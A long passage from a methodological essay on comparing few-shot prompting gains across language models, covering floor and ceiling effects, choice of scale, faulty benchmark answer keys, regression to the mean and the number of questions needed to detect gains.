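A better test would measure how much each model needs the examples and how well it can use them before looking at the gain. The evaluator could invent a rule for sorting complaints into four categories and test several models on the same questions with four prompts. One would only name the categories, one would state the rule, one would give examples without the rule, and the last would give both the rule and examples. All four should specify the same answer format. The hypothetical scores below, in percent, show what the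 explanation predicts.

| Model | Categories only | Rule in words | Examples | Rule and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot apply the rule | 25 | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| Can apply the rule | 25 | 90 | 75 | 92 |

The first column shows how much a model needs examples, and the second shows whether it can apply the rule when given it. Examples should help most when a model can apply the rule but the prompt doesn't state it. They should add little once the prompt states the rule.

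A large gain from examples in a model that can't apply the rule even when the prompt states it would count clearly against this explanation. So would a gain just as large when the prompt already contains the rule, because the examples must then be supplying something else. If a model applied the stated rule well but gained nothing from the examples, it might be unable to work out the rule from a few cases. To check, the evaluator could ask it to write down the rule after reading the examples. If it wrote the rule correctly but still sorted the complaints no better than before, that would also count against the explanation, because the model would have had both the information and the ability to apply it.

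## Comparing gains when scores are near the floor or the ceiling

A model with a high baseline score has little room to gain points, and a model that mostly guesses can improve a good deal while its score hardly changes. Comparisons of gains between weak and strong models, such as Guo and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.2, have to account for both effects.

### Equal effects can produce unequal gains

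A formula from educational testing shows how large the distortion can be:

p = c + (1 − c) × s(t), where s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here p is accuracy, c is the guessing rate and t is the model's ability, on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The logistic function, s, turns ability into the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens as it approaches 1. The model guesses the rest and gets a share c of them right. The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, credits the guessing term to Birnbaum (1968).

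Suppose three models take a four-option test, so that c is 25%, and a new prompt raises the ability of each by exactly 1.

| Ability before | Ability after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 28.6% | 33.9% | +5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 53.3% | 71.7% | +18 |
| 3 | 4 | 96.4% | 98.7% | +2 |

The prompt had the same effect on all three models, but their gains form an inverted U when plotted against their baselines. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that models with middling baselines make the best use of the prompt.

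### Four ways to express a gain

Percentage points are the simplest scale. The second is the share of errors removed, which compares the number of wrong answers before and after. The third is the normalized gain, which divides the gain by the room left above the baseline:

normalized gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The share of available points gained equals the share of errors removed, because the points available above the baseline are the model's errors. A model that goes from 80% to 92% gains 12 of the 20 available points and removes 12 of every 20 errors, which is 60% either way. The two measures differ only if the evaluator sets the ceiling below 100%.

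The fourth scale is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. The gain is the log-odds after the change minus the log-odds before it. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can first correct for guessing by replacing p with (p − c) / (1 − c). If the formula above is right, this corrected version recovers t.

The choice between these scales can reverse a comparison, as two invented models show.

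| Scale | Model A: 40% to 60% | Model B: 80% to 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 12 |
| Share of errors removed, or normalized gain | 33% | 60% |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Log-odds, corrected for guessing among four options | 1.25 | 1.11 |

A gains more points, but B removes a larger share of its errors and has the larger increase in log-odds. If the scores come from a four-option test, correcting for guessing puts A ahead again, because 40% is only slightly better than the 25% expected by chance.

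Which scale to use depends partly on what someone wants to know. Someone who wants to know how many more questions a model will get right needs the gain in points, while someone who has to deal with every mistake may care more that B now makes 60% fewer of them. Neither measure directly shows how much the prompt changed the model's ability.

We can use log-odds to answer that last question if accuracy follows the logistic formula, but that assumption needs to be checked. *Discourse on measurement* describes a similar problem in memory research, where scientists infer the strength of a memory from how often people recall it. The paper calls any assumption beyond "more recall means stronger memory" contentious at best.

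Each scale also has a weakness. A rise from 80% to 90% is a normalized gain of 50%, but a fall from 90% back to 80% is a loss of 100%. Log-odds gives the rise and the fall the same size but becomes infinite at a perfect score. A common remedy is to add a small number to the counts of right and wrong answers, but the choice of number is arbitrary and affects the size of the gain. If a model goes from 190 to 198 right answers out of 198, adding a half to each count gives a log-odds gain of 2.9, and adding one gives 2.2.

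### Differences that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a 100 km car journey. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recalled less after 20 seconds than after five, and recall fell further in one condition than in the other. He interpreted the same recall scores using four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. With two of the curves, the condition with the larger fall in recall had also lost more information. With another, both conditions had lost the same amount, and with the last, the condition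 with the larger fall in recall had lost less.

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of a prompt depends on the model here. An interaction is removable if it disappears when we stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others without changing the order of the scores. The difference in gains between A and B is removable because we can stretch the range from 80 to 92 until it is as long as the range from 40 to 60.

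Rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can't turn a rise into a fall. It therefore can't remove an interaction in which one model gains and the other loses, or in which the model that started behind ends up ahead. In Dwivedi and Soni's results, a single example raised the small Llama model's score and lowered the 70B model's. The scale can't explain that difference, though the parser or the choice of examples may.

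A result in which one model gains and the other stays exactly the same is harder to classify. In theory it is nonremovable, because a score that stays the same on one scale stays the same on every scale. But Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that small changes are very hard to detect near chance or the ceiling, so failing to find a change there is poor evidence that none occurred. If a model at 97% shows no gain while a weaker one gains ten points, the prompt may still have helped the stronger model. Few published interactions are clearly nonremovable. Wagenmakers and colleagues counted 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing and classified only four as nonremovable.

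Loftus showed that we can interpret some differences in points if we know only that the curve flattens as ability rises, as the logistic function does in its upper half. Suppose a weaker model goes from 70% to 75% and a stronger one from 85% to 90% on a test with written answers. The stronger model must have improved more, because each point near the top requires a larger rise in ability. But if the weaker model had gained more points, we couldn't tell which had improved more. Knowing only that the whole curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because it steepens in the lower half and flattens in the upper half.

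Loftus also described a test called double cancellation, which can detect a nonremovable interaction even when no scores cross. It requires at least three models and three prompts. The scores below are from his second numerical example, with models and prompts in place of his abstract labels.

| Model | Plain prompt | Examples | Examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 70 | 90 |
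| Middle | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Weak | 10 | 35 | 55 |

Suppose that, on some scale, each change of prompt adds the same amount to every model.

- The strong model with examples (70) beats the middle model with examples and reasoning (65). The strong model's lead over the middle one must therefore be worth more than adding reasoning.
- The middle model with the plain prompt (45) beats the weak model with examples (35). Its lead over the weak model must therefore be worth more than adding examples.

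The strong model's lead over the weak one is therefore larger than the combined effect of examples and reasoning. The strong model with the plain prompt should then beat the weak model with both, but it scores 50 and the weak model scores 55. No scale can make each prompt's effect the same across these models. With real scores, the evaluator would also have to show that each of these differences is larger than chance would produce.

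### Applying the scales to the text-sorting tests

On the text-sorting tests, examples usually added more points for Qwen3-8B than for GPT-5.2. The table covers the four tests on which examples raised both models' scores when neither was asked to reason.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, points | GPT-5.2, points | Qwen3-8B, errors removed | GPT-5.2, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 7.5 | 0.8 | 35% | 7% |
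| Film reviews | 1.7 | 1.5 | 22% | 27% |
| Irony | 12.6 | 1.4 | 25% | 10% |
| Sarcasm | 11.9 | 1.1 | 18% | 6% |

On film reviews, Qwen gained slightly more points but GPT-5.2 removed a larger share of its errors, so these results don't show that examples helped Qwen more. On the other three tests, Qwen gained more points and also removed a larger share of its errors, so GPT-5.2's smaller room for improvement can't explain the difference. Qwen's strong preference for the wrong label could still explain much of its gain on sarcasm.

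The share of errors removed is a strict test of the claim that the weaker model gained more, because when two models' abilities rise equally, the stronger one removes a larger share. In the first table, all three models' abilities rose by 1, and they removed 8%, 39% and 62% of their errors. If the model with the lower baseline still removes the larger share, its ability must have risen more, provided the logistic formula holds. It must also have gained more points, since it started with more errors.

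This check doesn't require a correction for guessing. According to the formula, the error rate is

1 − p = (1 − c) × (1 − s(t))

and the factor (1 − c) cancels when we divide the errors after the change by the errors before it.

### When stronger models seem to gain more

The same tendency can make stronger models look better at using help. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) let models attempt each problem up to 20 times, judging their own answers and seeing their earlier attempts. This method differs from few-shot prompting, but comparing gains raises the same problem. On each test they describe, a model's baseline correlated positively with its normalized gain, calculated from its best score across the attempts. The correlation ranged from 0.24 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems to 0.97 on a coding test, and averaged 0.50. They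 concluded that stronger models are better at learning from feedback.

A positive correlation on this scale can arise even if every model benefits equally. The hypothetical models below answer questions with no options to guess from, and each model's ability again rises by 1.

| Baseline | Score after | Gain in points | Normalized gain | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | 1 |
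| 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 | 56% | 1 |
| 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 60% | 1 |

Baseline accuracy correlates at −0.99 with the gain in points and at almost +1 with the normalized gain. An evaluator could use these results to claim that weak models benefit more, that strong models benefit more, or that there is no difference.

Tu and colleagues may be right about their models. A weak model probably gives itself worse feedback, and they observed that GPT-5 mini's feedback was too unreliable to help GPT-5 much on the olympiad problems. But the correlations alone don't establish their conclusion. Recalculating the correlations in points and log-odds would show whether the conclusion depends on the scale. Normalized gains are also unstable near the ceiling, especially on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. A model that solves 27 of them misses three, so one more correct answer is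 a normalized gain of 33%.

### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

The calculations so far assume that a perfect model would score 100%. But a model that solves a question correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. If the key is wrong for a share f of the questions, a perfect model scores only 1 − f, which reduces the room above the baseline by f.

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. A model that scores 96% gets 190 right and about eight wrong. If the answer key is wrong on four of those eight, better reasoning can add at most two percentage points. A prompt that corrected three of the other four would remove 38% of all the errors but 75% of the model's genuine errors.

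Errors in the answer key can make an improvement look like a loss. If a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, its answer is marked correct, and its score falls when a new prompt leads it to the right answer.

Recent audits suggest that such faults are common. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the 2,500 very hard questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Verification raised the accuracy of eight leading models by an average of seven to ten points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or answer had been wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics tests it audited and attributed 63% of the error cases its experts examined to the test materials. It cautions that scores before and after the audit are not strictly comparable on some tests, because its experts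 removed questions or used their judgement to repair them.

The problem also affects image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) scored 103 models on 10,980 images and found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images with questionable labels. On one set of images, accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. This scoring can't lower accuracy, because it only adds acceptable answers. On another set, ImageNet-A, the best score changed by only 0.4 points because the study's judges missed almost all the label errors that its annotator found, so a small change doesn't necessarily mean that a test has few label errors.

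Using several tests doesn't always protect against faulty questions, because new tests often reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later tests, sometimes copied into many variants of one question. It also found questions with duplicate options or no single best answer.

With only eight errors left, a subject expert can read all of them. The expert should also read a sample of the answers marked right, since some may be wrong. If a question fails this check, the evaluator should remove it or correct its reference answer for every model and every prompt.

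### What rescaling cannot recover

At the floor, the test may be too hard to detect abilities the model has. By the formula, raising a model's ability from −6 to −5 would raise its score on a four-option test from 25.2% to 25.5%. On 198 questions, the standard error of each score is about three points, so this improvement would be too small to detect. The same prompt might produce a clear gain on easier questions, so a score that stays at chance doesn't show that the model can't use examples.

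Stretching the scale can't solve this, because the data don't contain the difference. Choi tested the equivalent problem at the ceiling, using simulated people whose true abilities were known. The test compared two scoring methods, one with the usual unlimited ability scale and one with a scale from 0 to 1. Choi raised the group's average ability until about a quarter of the people answered every question correctly.

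| Average ability | Perfect scores | Correlation in the top fifth, unlimited scale | Correlation in the top fifth, scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 |

The correlations show how well each method ranked the top fifth of people by true ability. Both methods got much worse, by almost the same amount, as the test became too easy. People who answer every question correctly have identical results, so no method can tell them apart. When Choi reanalysed a law school admission test, people with perfect scores were estimated to be at 67%, 75% or 100% of full mastery, depending on the method.

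The same problem can occur even when the baseline is in the middle of the range. Suppose half the questions on a test are very easy and half are very hard, with difficulties of −3 and +3 on the ability scale and no answer options to guess from. A model with an ability of 0 gets 95% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones right, which averages to 50%. If its ability rises by 1, it gets 98% and 12%, and its total rises by only five points. The log-odds of the total rise by only 0.20, compared with the rise of 1 in ability. On a test with questions of medium difficulty, the same rise in ability would have added 23 points. An evaluator should therefore check accuracy on the easy and hard questions separately before treating 50% as a safe baseline.

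### Tests that no longer separate strong models

When several models score close to the ceiling, the test can no longer distinguish between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. They call it stagnant if the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, in which case the scores of better models may differ again later.

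They measure this with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five scores are very close together compared with the expected noise. Of the 60 tests studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how they estimate the noise. By default, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 96% and 93% on GPQA Diamond. Treating its 198 questions as 14 gives an index of 0.88, which they class as high, while using all 198 gives 0.18, which they class as low. They report that the two methods rank the tests similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but put only 18.3% of the tests in the same category out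 of five.

Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated. This is partly due to how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index. They also found no benefit from keeping the questions private, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Older tests were somewhat more saturated, although the trend was not statistically significant.

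Models' written solutions to a saturated test may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and collected correct solutions to them from models released in the next half-year. A language model compared these solutions in pairs with those of the older models, whose abilities were already known. The study used the comparisons to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions. Across 16 models, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, about a fifth that of a method that used only the saturated scores.

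The score-only method was easy to beat, however, because it assigned every newer model the average ability of the older ones. A fairer comparison would have assumed some progress every half-year. The pairwise method was also unreliable over time. It failed to beat the score-only method in four of ten earlier trials in mathematics and science, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025.

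In principle, an evaluator could use such comparisons to see whether a prompt improves solutions that were already correct. The study didn't test this. Examples also change the length and style of a model's solutions, so the judge might mistake a change in style for a change in ability.

### A procedure for comparing gains

The best remedy is to choose questions that keep the baselines away from the floor and the ceiling. On a four-option test, a reasonable target is a baseline between about 40% and 85%. Under the logistic formula, a small rise in ability within that range adds at least 64% as many points as it would at the steepest part of the curve. For questions without answer options, the equivalent range is 20% to 80%. The evaluator should choose the questions from pilot results and then measure the baselines again, because questions chosen for their low scores tend to produce higher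 scores the next time, as the next section explains.

A single set of questions may not suit both a very weak and a very strong model. In that case, the evaluator can add questions of intermediate difficulty and compare the models on those. Giving each model a different test would make it hard to separate the effect of the prompt from the difference between the tests.

After removing faulty questions, the evaluator should report each gain in percentage points and as a share of errors removed. A claim that one model gained more should hold on both scales. The share of errors removed is the stricter test when the claim is that the weaker model gained more. Points are the stricter test when the claim is that the stronger model gained more, provided both baselines are in the upper half of the curve. Below that, log-odds corrected for guessing should replace the share of errors removed. For example,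 a rise from 30% to 36% is larger than a rise from 5% to 10% in points and in share of errors removed, but smaller in log-odds.

Researchers in other fields use similar rules. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of how genes and environment combine, calls an interaction scale-independent only if it is statistically significant on every scale considered. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* checked its results on accuracy, response time and several transformations of response time. Finding an interaction on two scales is still weaker evidence than finding a nonremovable one, since the result might differ on a third scale. If the interaction isn't significant on one of the scales, the test may just have had too few questions.

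If the scales rank the gains differently, as they do for models A and B, the evaluator can report that A gained more points and B's error rate fell by a larger proportion, but the scores don't show that the prompt helped either model more.

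## Testing whether the gain really depends on the baseline

To find out whether weaker models gain more, researchers often plot each model's gain against its baseline. Chance errors in the baseline are enough to make the line through the points slope downwards, even when a prompt helps every model equally and no score is near the floor or the ceiling.

Suppose two models would each get 75% of questions right in the long run, and examples raise both to 85%. In the zero-shot test, one scores 72% and the other 78% by chance. If both then score 85% with examples, the first appears to gain 13 points and the second 7. The error that lowers the first model's baseline by three points also raises its apparent gain by three points, so it shifts the model along both axes of the plot.

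This is regression to the mean. A result that was extreme partly by chance tends to be less extreme when measured again. The normalized gain has the same problem. Its true value is 40% for both models, but the measured values are 46% and 32%.

### How large the false slope can be

Write t for a model's true baseline accuracy, g for its true gain, and e₀ and e₁ for the errors in its two scores. Then

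measured baseline = t + e₀

measured gain = g + e₁ − e₀

The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of these two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the variance of the baseline. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If g has nothing to do with t, only the errors contribute to the covariance, and

false slope = −(error variance − error variance shared by both prompts) / (true variance + error variance)

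Suppose few-shot prompting raises every model's true accuracy by the same amount. Suppose also that the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and each score has a standard error of 3 points, which is about right for 200 questions at 75%. If the baseline and few-shot scores have independent errors, the expected slope of gain against baseline is −9/(25 + 9), or −0.26. A model that scores ten points lower than another at baseline will then seem to gain 2.6 points more on average.

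Using the same questions for both prompts makes the false slope smaller. A set of questions that happens to suit a model raises both of its scores, and that part of the error cancels out of the gain. If the two scores share half their error variance, the slope is −4.5/34, or −0.13. Half is realistic, because the counts Cheng and colleagues gave for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K imply that the zero-shot and few-shot scores shared about 42% of their error variance.

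Researchers could easily report such a slope as evidence that weaker models benefit more. With 28 models and independent errors, the correlation between baseline and gain would average about −0.36 and would be statistically significant nearly half the time. Testing more models would make this false result significant more often. Using more questions would bring the slope in this example closer to zero, from −0.71 with 30 questions to −0.04 with 2,000.

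Psychologists have made this mistake in research on training memory and attention. Smoleń, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018), in *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable*, cite correlations between starting score and gain as strong as −0.89, which researchers had taken as evidence that weaker people benefit more. In their simulations, a true correlation of zero appeared as −0.33. Predicting the final score from the starting score, instead of using the gain, produced the same false effect.

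### Comparing the slope with what error would produce

Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with the slope that error alone would produce. They simulated blood pressure readings for 100 patients whose response to treatment did not depend on their first reading. The measured slope was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to −0.29. Error alone would produce a slope of −0.31, which lies inside the interval, so the data gave no good evidence of a real relationship, although a test against zero would have found one.

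The comparison requires an estimate of the error, which biologists often don't have but evaluators of language models can calculate from the number of questions and the answers to each. In the tests by Aali and colleagues, the best gain fell by about 4.4 points for every ten-point increase in the baseline, a slope of −0.44. Error alone would produce a slope of only about −0.01, because the baselines were far apart and each was an average over seven tests.

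The same calculation applies to *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), in which a small model writes a hint before a larger one answers a question about an image. Across 17 pairings of a model with a test, the gain fell by about 1.9 points for every ten points of baseline accuracy. The study did not correct for regression to the mean, but its tests had 628 to 5,000 questions each and its baselines were widely spread, so measurement error would account for only about 0.1 of those 1.9 points. The paper's explanation, that strong models have fewer wrong answers left to fix, is much more plausible than regression to the mean.

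### Four ways to correct the comparison

Each of the usual remedies works only under some conditions. The table shows the average slope three of them would give in invented cases, with the same 5-point spread and 3-point error as before. In the last two cases, the errors are independent and the true gains also vary for reasons unrelated to the baseline, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Case | True slope | Gain against baseline | Split halves | Oldham | Blomqvist |
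|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, independent errors | 0 | −0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal gains, half the error variance shared | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Gains vary, but not with the baseline | 0 | −0.26 | 0 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Gains vary and fall as the baseline rises | −0.40 | −0.56 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.40 |

In the split-halves method, the evaluator divides the questions at random, takes each model's baseline from one half, and measures its gain on the other. The two halves have separate errors, so the false slope disappears. But the baseline now comes from half as many questions, and its larger error flattens any real slope. In simulations by Smoleń and colleagues, using a separate baseline measure weakened a true correlation of −0.57 to −0.27, which was too weak to detect with 28 people. The method is therefore good for checking whether a relationship exists, but it gives a poor estimate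 of the relationship's size. The evaluator also needs answers to individual questions and must keep near-duplicates in the same half.

**Oldham's method** needs only the scores before and after, and correlates the gain with their average. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, explain that this correlation is zero exactly when the scores are equally spread out before and after. Anything else that changes the spread can therefore easily distort the result. If some models gain more than others for reasons unrelated to their baseline, the later scores spread out, and stronger models seem to benefit more. In the table's last case, this widening exactly offsets the narrowing caused by the real relationship, so the correlation is zero. A ceiling can also narrow the spread of the later scores.

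**Blomqvist's correction.** This removes the expected effect of error from the slope:

corrected slope = (measured slope + k) / (1 − k)

where k is the error variance as a share of the total variance of the baselines. In simulations of children's weight by Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, it recovered the true relationship on average when k was accurate. But the formula assumes independent errors. If both prompts use the same questions, it overcorrects, as the table's second row shows. The k in the numerator should then include only the error that the prompts do not share.

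The correction is also imprecise. Fontanari and Santos found that the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one with 100 subjects, and became unstable below 50. Few studies of prompting test that many models. *Measured or Real?* (2026), which is about measurements taken from trained models, advises against correcting a correlation for noise unless both measurements are clearly more than noise. Otherwise, researchers should report that the data don't support a correction.

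**A joint model.** This uses every answer instead of each model's total score. One version is

log-odds of a right answer = a + d + u + c × (g + h)

Here a is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and u is how well that question suits that model. The variable c is 0 for the plain prompt and 1 for the prompt with examples. The effect of examples on that model is g, and any extra effect on that question is h. The evaluator then estimates the correlation between a and g across models. Including u accounts for the error that the two prompts share.

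Leaving out h can distort the result. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) found in simulations that when a treatment's effect depends on how commonly patients report a symptom, the estimated link between baseline and benefit is biased unless the statistical model allows for that dependence. The equivalent here would be few-shot examples that help mainly on hard questions. A joint statistical model requires answers from every language model to every question under both prompts, and enough language models to estimate a correlation. It also assumes that the log-odds scale is appropriate.

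### Two studies of language models

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, applied the older methods to forecasting. They asked seven models for the probability of 40 events, first without evidence and then with three increasingly detailed briefings, and measured how far the forecasts moved towards the real outcome. This movement correlated at −0.55 with the quality of the starting forecast. Under Oldham's method, the correlation was −0.02, which they took as a sign that the first result was an artefact. But Blomqvist's correction changed the slope only from −0.582 to −0.564.

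Those two results conflict. Oldham's method can hide a real relationship when gains vary for other reasons, and the variation here was large. The models' average starting forecasts differed by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their total movement differed by roughly 0.09. Blomqvist's correction has a weakness too, because Jenkins and Cardei estimated the error by asking for each forecast three times. That accounts for inconsistent answers but not for chance in which 40 questions they chose. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.55 could also be due to chance, so these data don't show whether the gain depends on the baseline.

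Jenkins and Cardei's comparison of three sets of questions is more informative. On two sets, the models with worse starting forecasts improved faster, and on the third they improved more slowly. Because the direction of the relationship depends on the questions, it can't be a general rule about weak and strong models. They therefore recommend reporting a version of Hake's normalized gain and taking the starting forecast into account when comparing models.

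Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, examined how model updates change accuracy on individual questions. He asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on many questions changed a great deal. Of the 454 questions that the old version answered correctly at most 20% of the time, accuracy clearly rose on 163 and clearly fell on none. Of the 187 that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, accuracy clearly fell on 105 and clearly rose on none. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

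Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to check whether chance could explain these changes. For Llama, the 321 improvements and 270 declines both exceeded 229, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, the 306 improvements barely exceeded Qwen's threshold of 299, and the 254 declines did not. This check covers only the total number of changes, not how they relate to the baseline.

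Part of that relationship comes from how Cacioli selected the questions. He left out questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. A question that the old version always got wrong therefore stayed in only if the new version sometimes got it right, so it had to show an improvement. For the same reason, any remaining question that the old version always got right had to show a decline.

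Random variation between repeated answers explains much less. Cacioli estimates that it made up about 3% of the variance in the old Llama's scores across all 2,000 questions, which would give a false slope of about −0.03. Different questions were apparently hard for the two versions. Cacioli also points out that Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, which regression to the mean would not explain. Still, the improvement on low-scoring questions doesn't show that the update made Llama better at hard questions in general.

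### Changing the baseline within one model

Even a correctly estimated slope doesn't show that a low baseline causes a large gain. Models with low baselines often also differ in age, size and training, and one of those differences may be the cause, so a recent model with an equally low baseline might gain nothing. Chiolero and colleagues give a similar warning about children's growth. Children who were already gaining weight quickly before a study will be heavier at its start and may keep gaining quickly, but not because of their starting weight.

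An evaluator can avoid many of these differences by comparing easy and hard questions within one model. The difficulty ratings should come from other models' results, because sorting by the tested model's own answers reintroduces regression to the mean. In Cheng and colleagues' counts, Llama 3.1 8B's overall score hardly changed, but sorting this way would make it seem to have gained 50 points on the questions it got wrong without examples and lost 8 on the rest.

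Baseline and gain can be related differently within one model than across models. In the hinting study, higher baselines went with smaller gains overall. But on three of the tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku gained more where its baseline was higher. It gained 3.3 points from a baseline of 61.6%, 6.4 points from 62.7% and 9.7 points from 71.6%. Those tests also differed in content, so an evaluator who wants to isolate difficulty should choose easy and hard questions on the same topic and in the same format.

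Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, offer another way to vary the baseline. The evaluator can give each one the same questions and examples. Because the checkpoints have the same size and design, those factors can't explain a gain that shrinks from one checkpoint to the next after correction for error. The checkpoints should come from a single phase of training, because instruction tuning changes how a model responds to a plain question. Even then, comparing them can't isolate the baseline completely, since later checkpoints may also be better at learning from examples.

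## How many questions are needed

The more questions a test has, the smaller the gain it can distinguish from chance. An evaluator can calculate the number needed in advance from the size of gain that would matter, the share of answers that change between the two prompts, and the acceptable risk of error. Many tests are too short. Dwivedi and Soni used 200 articles in their news-sorting study and estimated that they would have needed about 700.

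### The standard error of a score and of a gain

Right-or-wrong results have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's true accuracy. Averaging over n unrelated questions divides this by √n, so

standard error of an accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 75% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 3.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 69% to 81%.

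If each prompt were tested on its own set of questions, the variance of the gain would be the sum of the two scores' variances. With 200 questions per prompt, a rise from 75% to 79% would have a standard error of 4.2 points. Testing both prompts on the same questions reduces the standard error because the error that the two scores share cancels out.

Suppose that examples turn 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. The gain, g, is 4 points, and the prompts differ in correctness on a share d of the questions, here 16%. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gain. The squares of these numbers average d, since +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

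variance of the gain = (d − g²)/n

On 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.1584/200), or 2.8 points, a third less than with separate questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this kind of paired comparison a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it whenever two sets of results cover the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same formula and shows that it agrees closely with the sign test, which calculates how often coin tosses would split the changed answers as unevenly as observed.

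### The smallest gain a test can find

By convention, a gain is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no true gain. A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this threshold only half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting g equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

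n = 7.84 × (d − g²)/g²

| True gain | Questions if d = 8% | Questions if d = 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,560 | 3,130 |
| 4 points | 380 | 780 |
| 6 points | 170 | 340 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of questions, and doubling d roughly doubles it.

When the number of questions is already fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. With 200 questions and d at 16%, it is about 8 points. A measured gain must be at least 5.5 points to be significant, so a true gain of 4 points would be significant in only about 30% of such tests. Those significant results would average about 7 points, which exaggerates the true gain.

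Comparing two models' gains takes many more questions than measuring one gain. If the two gains have independent errors and the same d, their difference has twice the variance of a single gain. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable difference is about 11 points. Detecting a difference half as large as a single gain takes eight times as many questions as detecting that gain, because the smaller effect requires four times as many and the extra variance doubles that. For example, detecting a 4-point gain takes about 780 questions, while detecting the difference between a 4-point gain and a 2-point gain takes about 6,200.

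Examples can help both models on the same questions, so the errors in their measured changes may not be independent. The evaluator can account for this by subtracting one model's change from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of the average difference.

### Estimating d before the test

A pilot can provide an estimate of d, but a small pilot gives only a rough one. If eight of 50 answers change, d is 16%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 29%. Detecting a 4-point gain could then take anywhere from 400 to 1,400 questions. If 32 of 200 answers change, the range narrows to 560 to 1,060 questions. Planning for the upper part of the range is safer.

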